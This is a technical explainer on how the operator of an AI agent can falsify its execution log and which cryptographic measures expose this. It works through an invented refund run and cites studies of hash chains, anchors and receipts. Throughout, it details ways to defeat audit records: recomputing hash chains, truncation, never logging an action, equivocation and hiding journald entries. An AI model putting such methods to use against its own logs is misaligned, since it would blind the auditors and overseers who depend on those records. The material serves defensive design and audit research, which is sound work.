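# How an operator can falsify the execution log of an AI system

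## What an execution log records and who can change it

An execution log is the ordered record of what an AI system received, produced and did in one run. Logs matter most for AI agents, systems in which a language model uses other software to do things such as look up orders, edit code or send payments. If such an action goes wrong, or a customer disputes it, the log is often the only account of how it happened. The operator, the party that runs the system, normally writes the log and keeps it on its own machines, so it can change the log. The verifier is the customer, auditor, regulator or court that has to judge the log afterwards. The verifier was not present at the run and often has nothing to compare the log with.

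A language model by itself takes in text and produces text. A program called the harness makes it an agent by running it in a loop. The harness sends the model a context, which contains instructions, the user's request, a description of the available tools and whatever has happened so far. The model replies with text or with a tool call, which is a structured request to another program, for instance to look up an order. The harness carries out the call, adds the tool output (whatever the other program returned) to the context and sends the longer context back to the model, which may reply with another call. According to *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), such loops range from a handful of calls to thousands of steps, and end when the model stops or reaches a limit on steps, time or cost.

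The recorder, usually part of the harness, writes an entry for each event: a model reply, a tool call with its arguments, a tool output, a human approval. Even a log that nobody has falsified leaves out some of what happened, and proposals differ on whether it should include the agent's reasoning. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends that developers log the reasoning, including plans the agent rejected. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a recorder that omits it, because reasoning varies between model versions and because model providers may forbid logging it by contract.

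Researchers who test agents rely heavily on these logs. Kirgis and colleagues argue that a pass or fail score does not show how an agent reached its result. Log readers have found failures such as agents that refunded or charged customers more than double the correct amount. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) uses logs to check whether a cybersecurity test of 40 tasks had worked as intended. Companies also need logs to reconstruct incidents, and regulation increasingly requires companies to keep them.

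Few of these readers can check what they read. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, audited the source code of sixteen agent frameworks and found that only the harness wrote the log in all of them. Thirteen frameworks kept nothing that an outsider could check without trusting the operator's software. The other three kept an append-only log, but the same software wrote it. A language model made these judgements, quoting file and line for each. A model from another company also found that no framework met the audit's test, though it gave one partial credit. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, reviewed 71 works on recording what agents do and found few reports of logs protected against modification.

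### The refund run

One invented run will serve as the example throughout. A shop uses an agent to handle refunds, and an honest log of the run has seven entries:

1. A customer asks for a refund of $4,800.
2. The model calls the order database.
3. The database returns a refund limit of $500.
4. A policy check returns the answer that a human must approve.
5. The payment tool pays $4,800.
6. A human approves.
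7. The model reports that the refund is complete.

The payment came before the approval, and it was $4,300 over the limit. The shop is the operator and would like to hide one or both facts. It has five ways to do so:

- Editing: after the run, the shop changes the amount in entry 5 to $480, which is under the limit.
- Deleting: it removes entry 4, and no trace remains that the payment needed approval.
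- Reordering: it moves the approval ahead of the payment.
- Substituting a tool output: it has the recorder write a limit of $5,000 where the database returned $500.
- Process replay: it hands over the log of a different refund, one with a higher limit and a timely approval, as the log of this one.

### Hashes, chains and anchors

Most proposals for protecting logs combine a few old cryptographic tools. A hash function H turns data of any length into a short fingerprint, 32 bytes in the common SHA-256. Changing one character of the data changes the fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different inputs with the same fingerprint. A signer computes a digital signature from the data with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the holder of the private key signed exactly these data, but the signature is not evidence that the data are true.

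A hash chain links the entries of a log. In the form that dos Santos (2026), in *From Capability to Assurance in Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses*, gives for agents that probe computer systems for weaknesses, each entry e_i receives the hash

h_i = H(e_i || h_(i-1))

where || means that the two pieces of data stand one after the other, and h_0 is a fixed starting value. Suppose the shop changes the amount in entry 5 and leaves the hashes alone. A verifier who recomputes h_5 gets a different value from the stored one. The shop can avoid this by recomputing h_5, h_6 and h_7, after which the chain is consistent again. That takes three hash computations and no secret.

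Cutting off the end of a log is easier still. *BioFirewall* (2026), a design for biosecurity screening of AI agents, points out that the opening part of a valid chain is itself a valid chain. Without entries 6 and 7, the refund log looks like the log of a shorter run. To notice the cut, a verifier needs the last hash or the number of entries from a source outside the log.

A secret key makes the hashes harder for outsiders to recompute. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) tests a chain in which each hash also depends on such a key. The paper reports 500 alterations to ten-entry logs, 100 of each of five kinds: changing a field, deleting an entry, swapping entries, forging a hash, and splicing a forged hash into the next entry. The check detected all of them. But the result depends on the attacker lacking the key, and an operator who runs the recorder normally has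 it.

A Merkle tree lets an auditor check one entry without seeing the rest. It hashes each entry, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until one hash, the root, is left. Any change to any entry changes the root. The seven entries of the refund log make a tree of eight leaves if the last one counts twice. To check the payment, an auditor who holds the root needs entry 5 and three hashes, and learns nothing about the customer's other data. A log of a thousand entries would require about ten hashes. *PDFS* (2018) describes how the computer scientists Crosby and Wallach used such trees to build logs for an untrusted logger. The logger has to prove to auditors that every entry is still present and that each version of the log extends the earlier ones.

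None of this stops an operator who can rebuild the whole structure. To detect a rebuilt log, the verifier needs an anchor, which is a hash of the log stored where the operator cannot change it. The shop might send h_7 to an auditor right after the run, publish it in a public log or write it to a blockchain. It might also get a trusted timestamp, for which an outside authority signs the hash together with the current time. The timestamp proves that the log existed by then, but not that the events happened at the recorded times. A shop could write a false log in the evening and have it stamped the same evening. The options also differ in whom one has to trust. According to Bindschaedler and colleagues, a timestamping authority or a public log works if the disputing parties agreed on it beforehand, while a public blockchain needs no such agreement. With any of these options, someone still has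 to hand over the log entries, because if they are lost, the hash shows only that a log once existed.

### What "undetectable" means

Whether a verifier can detect a falsified log depends on what information the verifier has. In what follows, a falsified log is undetectable to a verifier if it passes every check that this information allows. A customer who has only the log may be unable to detect an edit that is obvious to a bank with its own payment records.

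A verifier who has only the log can recompute the chain and look for contradictions. If the shop edits the payment down to $480 but forgets that the model's final message mentions $4,800, a careful reader will find the mismatch. If the shop also fixes the message and recomputes the hashes, the log will contain no evidence of the edit. To measure how well readers detect careful changes, Dai and colleagues altered one item in each of 115 agent logs and gave readers the altered and clean copies in separate sessions. One AI model flagged 49% of the altered copies as altered, and 5% of the clean ones. Another flagged 85% of the altered copies, but also 42% of the clean ones. Human annotators, judging by majority, flagged 37% of the altered copies and 10% of the clean ones. These rates are for changes that a strong model could not spot even with both copies side by side, so they are little guide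 to how often readers would catch clumsy forgeries.

An anchor gives the verifier a fixed point to check the log against. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), which concerns robots controlled by language models, defines the guarantee as a game in which the attacker receives the complete log, changes it at will and wins if the new version still matches the old anchor. Winning would require two different inputs with the same hash, so the chance is negligible. An anchor also exposes equivocation, in which the shop keeps two versions of the log and shows one to the customer and the other to the auditor. Each version is a valid chain, and in the tests of the Agent Flight Recorder only the configuration with an anchor revealed the second one. An anchor does not show that entries written before the deposit are accurate, so if the log already gave the limit as $5,000, the anchor would preserve that figure.

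For that, the verifier needs a copy that the operator did not write. The payment company knows that it paid $4,800 and when. The company that supplies the model may also keep its own copy of every exchange. Dai and colleagues retrieved 708 such copies from one provider, and each matched the record they had kept outside the harness byte for byte. Some systems deliberately produce such evidence in the form of receipts, which are signed statements from the party that received or answered a request.

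Receipts also have gaps. *Notarized Agents* (2026), which proposes receipts from the services an agent calls, acknowledges that an empty collection of receipts may mean that the agent did nothing or that it acted outside the network. A service may also collude with the operator, and whoever keeps the receipts may withhold some. *ClaimReceipt* (2026) states more generally that no receipt system can detect a transaction that never reached the witness. In the refund run, an outside witness records the amount and time of the payment, but if an employee gives the approval by clicking a button in the shop's own software, no outside witness records the time of the click.

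The verifier may also be able to run a step again (re-execution). This works well for the policy check if it is a fixed rule, because the same amount and the same limit must give the same answer. It works less well for the database, whose limit may have changed since, or for the model, which can answer the same question differently each time. Repeating the payment would pay the customer twice. A re-run also needs the original input, and the operator might supply a different one. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) addresses this by logging a hash of each input, signed by the preceding party in the chain, so that a different input does not match. If both parties collude, they can present a consistent fabrication, and the paper claims no end-to-end guarantee for that case.

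### A dishonest operator and a compromised machine

Much of the literature on tamper-evident logs deals with falsification by an intruder rather than by the operator. Bindschaedler and colleagues assume that the machine is trustworthy until an intruder takes it over at some time t_c. From then on, the intruder can edit, delete and reorder entries or show different versions to different people. The system is meant to protect entries written before t_c, provided that, for example, the anchors are still available or a copy of the log exists on another machine. It offers no guarantees for entries written after a full takeover.

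Suppose the shop is honest and deposits h_4 just before the payment, and an intruder takes over at that moment. The intruder can invent everything from entry 5 onwards, but can't change the recorded $500 limit or the demand for human approval without being detected, so a verifier will still see that the payment needed approval. The less often the shop anchors its log, the more an intruder can rewrite. If the shop logs one entry per second and anchors every hundred entries, an intruder can rewrite up to 100 seconds of history.

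If the shop is dishonest from the start, t_c is zero and there is no honest history to protect. It can write the false limit into entry 3 during the run, then chain, sign and anchor it, and every check on the chain will pass. Dai and colleagues tested this by adding a hash chain to the log of aider, a coding agent, and making the program falsify its log during the run. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The chain passed verification in all 28 runs.

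Several designs explicitly exclude this case. *AuditWeave* (2026), an evidence log for AI-assisted work, assumes that events are recorded honestly when they are captured, and leaves defense against an attacker who recomputes the entire chain to future work. *AuthGuard-R* likewise assumes that the component that creates the entries does so correctly. These assumptions are reasonable for a company guarding against outside attackers, but a customer in a dispute with the company can't take honest recording for granted.

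### Existing lists of threats

Lists of ways to tamper with a log predate AI agents. *Authenticated Append-only Skip Lists*, a design for logs of any kind, aims to detect modification, removal and reordering, and most of the recent papers list the same three. MITRE, an American non-profit that maintains public catalogues of attack techniques, has several relevant entries. *Audit Log Manipulation* covers injecting, changing, deleting and forging log entries. *Logs can be manipulated on the device* adds false timestamps and restoring a device to an earlier state. The entry closest to AI, *Manipulate User LLM Chat History*, covers an attacker who edits or deletes a user's conversations with a chatbot to hide the attack.

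| List | Who tampers | Edit | Delete | Reorder | Substitute tool output | Present another run's log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dos Santos | anyone who can rewrite the log | yes | yes | yes | yes, in stored evidence | no |
| *AuthGuard-R* | holder of the finished log | yes | yes | yes | alters stored evidence | no |
| Bindschaedler and colleagues | intruder on the machine | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
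| *AuditWeave* | anyone changing the stored log | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* | attacker without the key | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Dai and colleagues | the harness | yes | yes | no | yes, during the run | no |
| MITRE, audit logs | attacker with access to the log | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| MITRE, device logs | attacker on the device | timestamps | yes | by false timestamps | no | restores an earlier state |
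| MITRE, chat history | attacker with the user's access | yes | yes | no | no | no |

None of the lists here includes all five manipulations. dos Santos comes closest, with seven tests that cover removing, altering and reordering entries, substituting evidence, swapping the token that authorises the agent, cutting off the end of the log, and rebuilding the whole chain. Only the tests for removal, alteration and reordering have been run so far. Detecting a rebuilt chain depends on external anchoring, which exists only as a design.

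None of these lists includes process replay, perhaps because most of them cover only ways to damage a single log. An operator with thousands of genuine refund logs could instead present one of them, unaltered, as the log of a different run. *TRAP* (2026) studies replay of a single tool result. It tests whether an agent does something wrong after receiving a real result saved from another run, but not whether a verifier would accept the log of one entire run as that of another.

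Deletion, by contrast, has long occurred in practice. MITRE's *Disable or Modify Tools* (2026) names dozens of hacking groups and malicious programs that clear Windows event logs, some of them selectively. Because the culprits are intruders, MITRE's *Indicator Removal* (2017) recommends promptly forwarding log entries to a separate server that they can't reach. This helps against a dishonest operator only if someone else runs the server.

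## Editing entries after the run

The shop can change one entry to make the $4,800 payment look as if it needed no approval. Entry 4 of the refund log records the policy check's result as "approval required". After the run, perhaps when an auditor announces a visit, the shop changes this to "allowed". The payment in entry 5 now looks permitted, and the approval in entry 6 looks like an extra precaution. The payment company can't expose the edit from its own records, because they show only the payment, which the edit doesn't change.

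The edit leaves a contradiction that a verifier can detect if they know the shop's refund rule. Entry 3 still gives a limit of $500, and under the rule, a $4,800 payment should produce "approval required". To remove the contradiction, the shop would have to change the limit as well, or claim a different rule applied that day. A verifier who doesn't know the rule may wonder why the check allowed a payment so far over the limit, but can't prove that the check didn't allow it.

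### Why a plain file shows nothing

If the log is a text file, the operator can replace "approval required" with "allowed", and nothing else in the file depends on the old words. The operator can change a database row in the same way. Traces may remain elsewhere, such as in the file's modification time, the database's own journal of changes or last night's backup, but the operator administers all of these. It can reset the clock, and it decides which backups to keep.

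A hash chain makes later values depend on earlier entries. Real hashes are too long to follow by hand, so take a toy chain in which small numbers stand for the entries:

h_i = (7h_(i-1) + e_i) mod 97, with h_0 = 0

Here "mod 97" means the remainder after division by 97. For the entries 12, 30, 5 and 41, the chain runs as follows:

- h_1 = 7 × 0 + 12 = 12
- h_2 = 7 × 12 + 30 = 114, which leaves 17
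- h_3 = 7 × 17 + 5 = 124, which leaves 27
- h_4 = 7 × 27 + 41 = 230, which leaves 36

The operator changes the third entry from 5 to 9. If the operator leaves the stored values alone, a verifier who recomputes h_3 gets 31 where the log has 27. So the operator replaces 27 with 31 and recomputes the next value as 7 × 31 + 41 = 258, which is 64 modulo 97. The log now contains the values 12, 17, 31 and 64, which match its entries. It passes inspection unless someone outside the operator's control has a copy of the original final value, 36.

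The toy function is not secure. An operator who also changes the last entry from 41 to 13 gets 7 × 31 + 13 = 230, so the chain ends in 36 again and even a verifier who holds the 36 would accept the log. With SHA-256, nobody knows how to find a second change that cancels out the first.

Recomputing a real hash chain is fast. *AuditWeave* reports verifying a log of 100,000 events in 1.21 seconds on a single processor core. Verification recomputes every hash, so an operator could produce a full set of new hashes in roughly the same time.

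Several designs acknowledge the problem. In the current release of *BioFirewall*, the same administrator controls the log and the program that verifies it, so the chain detects accidental damage and tampering by people without administrator rights, but not a rewrite by the administrator. In *CLQT*, Qu and Chen (2026) test AI agents that manage share portfolios. Every run passes the chain check, but they note that the check offers no protection if someone replaces the whole store and recomputes the chain. Making the store append-only doesn't help if the operator also runs it. Brömme (2026) writes in *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* that such a log does not "remove the operator from the trust model".

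### What a mismatch tells the verifier

A program that checks a hash chain can often tell where a log was edited. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that decides on a separate machine whether an agent may use a tool, reports the first break in its log and whether the cause is a missing row, a link to the wrong predecessor or changed content. If the editor recomputed all the hashes, there is no break to find, and a verifier who has only the original final hash can tell that the log changed but not what changed.

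The auditor can still test guesses about what entry 4 originally said. A policy check has few possible answers, say "allowed", "denied" and "approval required". The auditor can put each one into entry 4, leave the rest of the log unchanged and recompute the chain. If "approval required" reproduces the final hash that the auditor received on the day, that was the original answer, because finding a different log with the same hash is infeasible. This fails if the shop also changed something hard to guess, such as a long message.

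A mismatch may also have an innocent cause. One program can write an amount as 4800 and another as 4800.0, which produces different hashes. Brömme therefore treats a fixed format for every event as part of the security design. With a fixed format, a dishonest operator also can't credibly blame a mismatch on the export software.

Some edits are legitimate, such as deleting personal data at the customer's request. *aiAuthZ* allows for this by computing each row's hash from the decision and a short digest of the content, rather than from the content itself. The operator can then erase the content and the chain will still verify, with a further row recording the erasure. The shop could therefore remove the customer's message from the refund log, but if it changed the decision from "approval required" to "allowed", the row's hash would change.

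### Testing the Agent Flight Recorder

Bindschaedler and colleagues measured what each layer of protection contributes. They built five configurations of their recorder, each adding something to the one before:

- plain text entries in JSON, a common format for structured data
- entries with fixed fields and a fixed binary encoding
- a hash chain
- a Merkle tree over every batch of 100 events
- an anchor on a blockchain for every batch

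They then generated a log of 10,000 artificial events and tampered with it at ten positions, eight spread through the log and two at its very end. To simulate a fork, they used a second recorder to write an alternative continuation of the log from a given position. The table gives the share of the ten positions at which the verifier detected the tampering.

| Attack | Plain or structured entries | Hash chain | Chain and Merkle trees | Chain, trees and anchors |
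|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Delete | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Reorder | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Fork | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The hash chain detected edits at nine of the ten positions tested, or 90%. It missed the edit to the last event because each event in this recorder contains the hash of the one before it, and no later event holds the last one's hash. The detection rate therefore depends on which positions the researchers chose. If an editor picked a position at random, the chain would miss one edit in 10,000. The Merkle trees also detect changes to the last event, because the recorder computes a tree when it closes a batch, and a later change to any event in the batch no longer matches that tree. No configuration raised a false alarm.

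The first three rows concern a careless editor who changes events but leaves all the hashes as they were, which the shop would not do. In the fork test, the hashes of the second version are all correct, as they would be if the shop changed entry 4 and recomputed its chain. Neither the chain nor the Merkle trees detected any of the ten forks. With anchors, the verifier detected all of them, because the roots of the forked batches differed from the ones on the blockchain.

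The protection takes little time. The median time to record an event was 20.3 microseconds with plain text and 47.6 with the full system. The increase is about 27 microseconds, though the paper mistakenly gives the total, about 48, as the added time. The slowest 1% of events took about 30 milliseconds or more, because closing a batch involves building a tree and signing a transaction. Storage rose from 272 to 512 bytes per event. On 38 events from real runs of a coding agent, the full system added about 14 microseconds.

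### The window before the next anchor

Bindschaedler and colleagues estimated the cost of frequent anchoring by sending 100 anchors to a test blockchain, measuring the computation each one used and projecting the fees for a log of 100,000 events. The window in the table is the longest time an event waits for its anchor if the system logs one event per second. A layer-2 network is a cheaper blockchain built on top of Ethereum.

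| Events per anchor | Window | Cost on Ethereum | Cost on a layer-2 network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | $68,850 | $22.95 |
| 100 | 100 seconds | $6,885 | $2.30 |
| 1,000 | about 17 minutes | $689 | $0.23 |

The prices assume fixed fees and an exchange rate of $2,500 for Ethereum's currency, and the paper calls them illustrative.

A system that logs one event per second is busy. If the shop handles one refund an hour, it writes seven entries an hour, and a batch of 100 takes more than 14 hours to fill. In that time the shop can change entry 4 and recompute everything after it without conflicting with any anchor. Anchoring after particular events makes more sense than anchoring after a set number of entries. *AuthGuard-R* suggests anchoring after every privileged action in high-risk settings. *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows* (Kao, 2026)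 recommends an anchor for each high-stakes event, such as giving a patient a controlled drug, and puts the saving from batching routine events at a factor of 10 to 100. At the layer-2 price, an anchor between entry 4 and the payment would cost about a quarter of a cent.

The operator could also delay an anchor on purpose, edit the log and then deposit the hash. Bindschaedler and colleagues list such delay among six limits of their system and note that someone outside has to watch whether anchors arrive regularly. A blockchain outage also delays anchors, so an operator could blame one for a deliberate delay. The list also includes lost entries, entries written after a full takeover, actions that bypass the recorder, the model's internals, and messages sent outside the recorded tools.

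The researchers ran the detection tests only once, on artificial events. They did not compare blockchain anchors with signed digests or a timestamping service, so the 100% detection rate for forks supports anchoring in general rather than blockchains in particular.

### Which attacker did the other tests simulate?

*AuditWeave* also reports 100% detection, in 2,000 trials. For each trial, the test program made a fresh log and then edited a field, swapped two events, deleted an event or inserted a forged one, with 500 trials of each kind. It did not recompute the chain. Insertion was the most careful attack, because the forged event can carry the correct hash of the event before it. Verification still fails at the next genuine event, which contains the hash of its old neighbour. The chain uses no key, so an attacker could have recomputed it and passed in all 2,000 trials, since verification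 only checks whether the hashes fit the events. The paper presents the trials only as a check that the software works as designed.

The 500 trials in *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* involve a stronger attacker. The log there contains human decisions on whether a halted agent may continue, and each entry has a value that depends on a secret key K:

HMAC(K, position || decision record || previous value)

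HMAC is a standard way to combine a hash function with a key. In the most elaborate attack, the test program forged the first entry's value and copied it into the second entry so that the link between them looked intact. Verification still failed at the first entry, because nobody can compute a valid value without the key, K. An attacker who had K could have recomputed the values for all ten entries and passed verification.

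The paper doesn't say who holds the key K, but in practice it is normally the operator. *Safety Does Not Compose* (2026) proves for a very similar chain that a changed log fails verification, because the attacker would need a new valid value for the first entry that differs. The proof assumes the attacker doesn't have the key, so it doesn't cover an operator who does.

An auditor who is given the key can write entries as well as check them, because the same key produces and verifies an HMAC. Either the auditor or the shop could then have written any given entry, and a court would have to decide which of them to believe. Yavuz, Ning and Reiter (2011) point out that logging schemes with shared keys don't allow public verification, which rules them out for uses such as public financial audits.

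Signatures by individual people help more. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* has the person who makes a decision sign it, together with the evidence for it, using a private key that only this person holds. The researcher changed five evidence fields, one at a time, in 200 signed records, and all 1,000 changed records failed verification. One of these fields is a hash of everything the agent had done up to that point. In the refund run, if the employee signed the approval in entry 6 this way, the signature would also cover entry 4. If the shop later changed "approval required" to "allowed" in that entry, the signed hash would no longer match. The protection fails if the shop has a copy of the employee's private key, or if the employee is willing to sign again.

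### Forward integrity

*Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1999) describes a method for protecting logs on a machine that an attacker might take over. It makes entries written before the takeover unreadable to the attacker and "impossible to undetectably modify or destroy". Bindschaedler and colleagues adopted the paper's distinction between entries written before and after a takeover.

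The method uses a new key for each entry. The logging machine starts with a secret key that it shares with a trusted computer elsewhere. After each entry, it computes the next key from the current one with a one-way function and deletes the old key. The trusted computer still has the first key, so it can derive the whole series and check every entry. An intruder who arrives at entry 5 finds the key for that entry and can derive all later ones, but can't work backwards to the key for entry 4. *Forward Integrity for Secure Audit Logs*, a 1997 technical report by Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee, had defined this property and named it forward integrity.

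Forward integrity helps protect an honest operator's log from an intruder, and in principle it also helps against an operator that decides to falsify the log only after the run. If the operator deleted the key for entry 4 during the run, it can't rewrite that entry a month later without detection. But a dishonest operator can copy the first key before the run and derive the rest at any time, and the verifier can't check that no copy exists. To prevent this, the first key would have to be kept in hardware that the operator can't read, or the operator would have to send its hashes to someone else during the run, which is anchoring.

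### The audit-tampering game

Cryptographers state a guarantee as a game between an adversary and a set of rules, so that it is clear what the adversary may do and what counts as success. In full, the *AuthGuard-R* game goes as follows:

1. A trusted component writes n entries and computes the final hash L_n.
2. L_n goes to an anchor outside the log store.
3. The adversary receives the entire log and may change, insert, delete or reorder entries, or cut off the end.
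4. The adversary wins if the changed log still verifies against L_n.

The adversary's advantage is its probability of winning. The theorem is that any efficient adversary has a negligible advantage if the hash function is collision resistant, meaning that nobody can feasibly find two different inputs with the same hash. "Negligible" means that the advantage eventually falls below 1 divided by any polynomial in the security parameter (roughly, the length of the hash) as that parameter grows.

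To see the proof on the refund log, suppose the shop changes entry 4 and the log still ends in the anchored h_7. The input to the fourth hash is now different. If that hash is unchanged, the shop has found a collision, which is two different inputs with the same hash. If it has changed, the input to the fifth hash is different too, and the same reasoning applies there. Since both versions end in h_7, their hashes must match at some step from 4 to 7, and the first match is a collision.

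*AuthGuard-R* includes each entry's position in its hash, which helps distinguish logs of different lengths. In the toy chain, which omits the position, an extra entry of 97 at the start has the hash 0, so the five entries 97, 12, 30, 5 and 41 end in 36, just like the original four. Kao's chain also omits the position, so a longer log could in principle match a shorter one if its opening entries had a hash of all zeros. Nobody knows how to find such entries for SHA-256, and anchoring the number of entries along with the final hash rules out such a match.

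The theorem needs an anchor that the adversary can't replace. *AuthGuard-R* offers a choice between signing the final hash and depositing it with a separate service. Signing is enough against an intruder without the key, but an operator that signs its own logs can also sign the new hash, so only the deposit protects against the operator. Kao's game for tamper detection similarly withholds the signing key from the adversary. The adversary may request signed evidence about any events and wins by producing valid evidence for an event it never asked about, which an operator with the key could do immediately.

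The game does not cover false entries or actions that the recorder never logged. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) proves that unlogged actions leave every signature and hash valid.

### Equivocation

An operator can equivocate by showing different versions of its log to different parties. It might show its auditor the version with "allowed", to look compliant, and its insurer the version with "approval required", to claim that the agent broke the rules and caused a loss.

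Kao proves a property called non-equivocation, which means that nobody can feasibly find two different logs with the same final hash. Despite its name, this property doesn't stop the shop from giving the auditor one final hash and the insurer another. In the toy example, the auditor would have 36 and the insurer 64, and neither would notice until they compared the numbers.

A public anchor can replace that comparison if both verifiers know where to look. Otherwise the shop could anchor both versions under different names and point each verifier to the matching one. In the design of Bindschaedler and colleagues, the recorder therefore announces in advance which blockchain account it will use. If two anchors from this account cover the same batch, the earlier one counts, and the later one is evidence of misconduct.

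The shop can also equivocate over time, by showing the same auditor a log in March and a rewritten version in June. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) describes a safeguard called a history tree, which is a Merkle tree that grows as entries arrive. Suppose the auditor received the root of the first four entries, R_4, just before the payment, and receives the root of all seven, R_7, at the end of the run. In a tree with eight leaves, the left half covers exactly the first four entries, so R_7 should be the hash of R_4 and the root of the right half. The shop supplies the right half's root, and the auditor computes the hash and compares it with R_7.

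If the shop has changed entry 4 in the meantime, the left half of its new tree no longer has the root R_4, and the shop cannot feasibly find a hash for the right half that makes the check succeed. The size of the proof grows only with the logarithm of the number of entries, so auditors can request one often even for long logs. The method works only if auditors make these requests and keep the roots they receive. If an auditor's first request comes after the edit, R_4 already covers the word "allowed", and later proofs will not reveal the change.

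## Deleting steps or whole runs

The shop can also falsify its record by leaving things out. There are five ways to do this, and a verifier needs different evidence against each:

- removing an entry from the middle of the log
- cutting off the end of the log, known as truncation
- never recording an action in the first place
- running the agent many times and keeping only the log of a favourable run
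- handing over the hash of an entry but withholding its content

### Three deletions in the refund run

Suppose the shop removes entry 4, in which the policy check asked for human approval. The log now goes straight from the $500 limit to the payment. As with an edit, the shop can recompute the hashes so that the chain verifies again, but an anchor of h_7 recorded at the end of the run would expose the deletion. The payment company can't confirm that the entry is missing, since it never saw the policy check. An auditor might ask why this log has no policy check when every other refund log has one.

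The shop could instead cut off entries 5 to 7. The log would then end with the request for approval, as if the agent had stopped to wait for a human. The shop wouldn't have to recompute any hashes, because the remaining ones are genuine. An anchor of h_7 would expose the cut, as would the payment company's records of the $4,800, but an anchor of h_4 from just before the payment would not, because it matches the shortened log.

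Finally, the shop could set its recorder to skip the payment tool. The log then has only six entries from the start. In them, the policy check requires approval, a human approves, and the model outputs a message that the refund is complete. The anchor is the hash of this incomplete log, so the log matches it.

| What the shop does | Hash anchored at the end of the run | Payment company's records |
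|---|---|---|
| Removes the policy check afterwards | expose the deletion | no evidence |
| Cuts off entries 5 to 7 afterwards | expose the deletion | show the payment |
| Never records the payment | match the false log | show the payment |
| Never records the policy check | match the false log | no evidence |

If the recorder never logs the policy check, the auditor can rely only on the shop's own rule that a $4,800 refund requires one.

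### Truncation

In 2008, Ma and Tsudik pointed out in *A New Approach to Secure Logging* that existing schemes, including Schneier and Kelsey's, did not detect truncation. Intruders have a motive to delete the newest entries, because those show the break-in. In Schneier and Kelsey's scheme, each entry's authentication code covers only that entry and the ones before it, so a shortened log still ends in a valid code. The trusted computer that checks the log has no expected number of entries to check against unless the logging machine writes entries at a fixed rate, and most systems write one only when something happens.

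Ma and Tsudik replaced the separate codes with a single tag for the whole log, which the machine updates after each entry:

t_i = H(t_(i-1) || MAC(A_i, e_i))

Here MAC is a keyed hash such as HMAC, and A_i is the key for entry i. As in Schneier and Kelsey's scheme, the machine replaces its key after each entry and erases the old one. It also erases the old tag. Suppose an intruder takes over after entry 7 and wants the log to end at entry 4. The shortened log needs the tag t_4, which the machine has already erased. The intruder finds only t_7 and the next key, and can't compute t_4 from them.

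The machine registers each log with the trusted computer at the start, so an intruder can't delete the whole log and pretend it never existed. The machine also writes a final entry when it closes the log. If that entry is missing, something interrupted the logging.

According to *Accountability of Things* (2023), later research found that the scheme leaks secrets. More recent designs also address truncation, and *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (2025) states that its system, Nitro, fully prevents it. But Ma and Tsudik assume that the logging machine behaves honestly until an attacker controls it. A dishonest shop could save t_4 during the run, or keep the first key and use it to compute a valid tag for any log, including one with a closing entry. An auditor would still know from the registration that a log exists.

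Truncation also affected journald, the logging program that many Linux distributions install by default. *Secure Logging in between Theory and Practice* (Dörre and Ottenhues, 2023) analysed its optional sealing feature. Journald divides time into periods of, for example, 15 minutes. It seals each period's entries with a tag, then replaces the key. If a period has no entries, journald replaces the key but writes no tag. An intruder could therefore delete the most recent sealed periods without the verification tool reporting an error, because deleted periods look the same as empty ones. The paper notes that empty periods are rare unless the computer is suspended, so a careful reader might still become suspicious. It recommends writing a tag for every period, including empty ones, and marking the last tag of each period.

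They also found a way to hide entries without deleting them. Journald uses an index to find entries, and the verification tool didn't check the index fully. An intruder could alter the index so that some searches missed entries.

The developers of systemd, which includes journald, apparently disagreed that any of this was a security vulnerability. Ubuntu lists the truncation problem as disputed and therefore marks its own releases as unaffected.

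### Actions that never reach the log

A hash chain can't reveal an action that was never in it. The proof in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* compares two possible histories. Suppose the shop claims that a human approved every refund over the limit in March. In the first history, the agent paid two such refunds, both with approval. In the second, it also paid a third without approval, and the recorder didn't log it. The shop's log is the same in both histories, so a verifier who reads only this log must reach the same verdict in both. Since the claim is true in the first history and false in the second, the only safe verdict is that the log can't settle it. Signatures and anchors don't help, because they are also the same in both histories.

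A record written by someone else can distinguish the two. In the paper's invented example, an agent's signed log contains three emails with attachments, but the mail gateway recorded four from the agent's account. The mismatch doesn't establish what happened, because the agent may have sent the fourth email by a route the recorder didn't cover, the log may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the same account. In the tests by Dai and colleagues, a log kept outside the harness exposed all 28 falsifications, none of which a hash chain had detected.

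Much security research does not address the manipulation of records. Heinzl and Nissl (2026), in *SoK*, checked 38 papers on systems that detect intruders from a computer's activity records. In 28 of them, the researchers either trusted the records or declared manipulation out of scope. None of the 38 explained which conclusions would still hold if records were deleted, delayed or forged.

If several incomplete logs exist, a verifier can estimate how many actions all of them missed. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) adapts capture-recapture, a method for estimating the size of a hidden population from overlapping lists. Suppose the telemetry (the activity data that the system sends out as it runs) contains 300 actions, and 180 of these also left a trace in the final state of the database, so the final state shows about 60% of actions. If it also shows 30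 actions that the telemetry missed, the telemetry probably missed about 50 in total, including about 20 that are in neither record.

Theodoro tested this by replaying agent sessions while shutting down and restarting the programs that forwarded the telemetry. In 269 of 277 runs, the 95% interval for the number of actions contained the true number. With the telemetry alone, the interval contained it in only 10 of those runs. Another 23 runs had technical faults. Counting them as failures gives 269 of 300, which is not enough to show that the method meets its 90% target.

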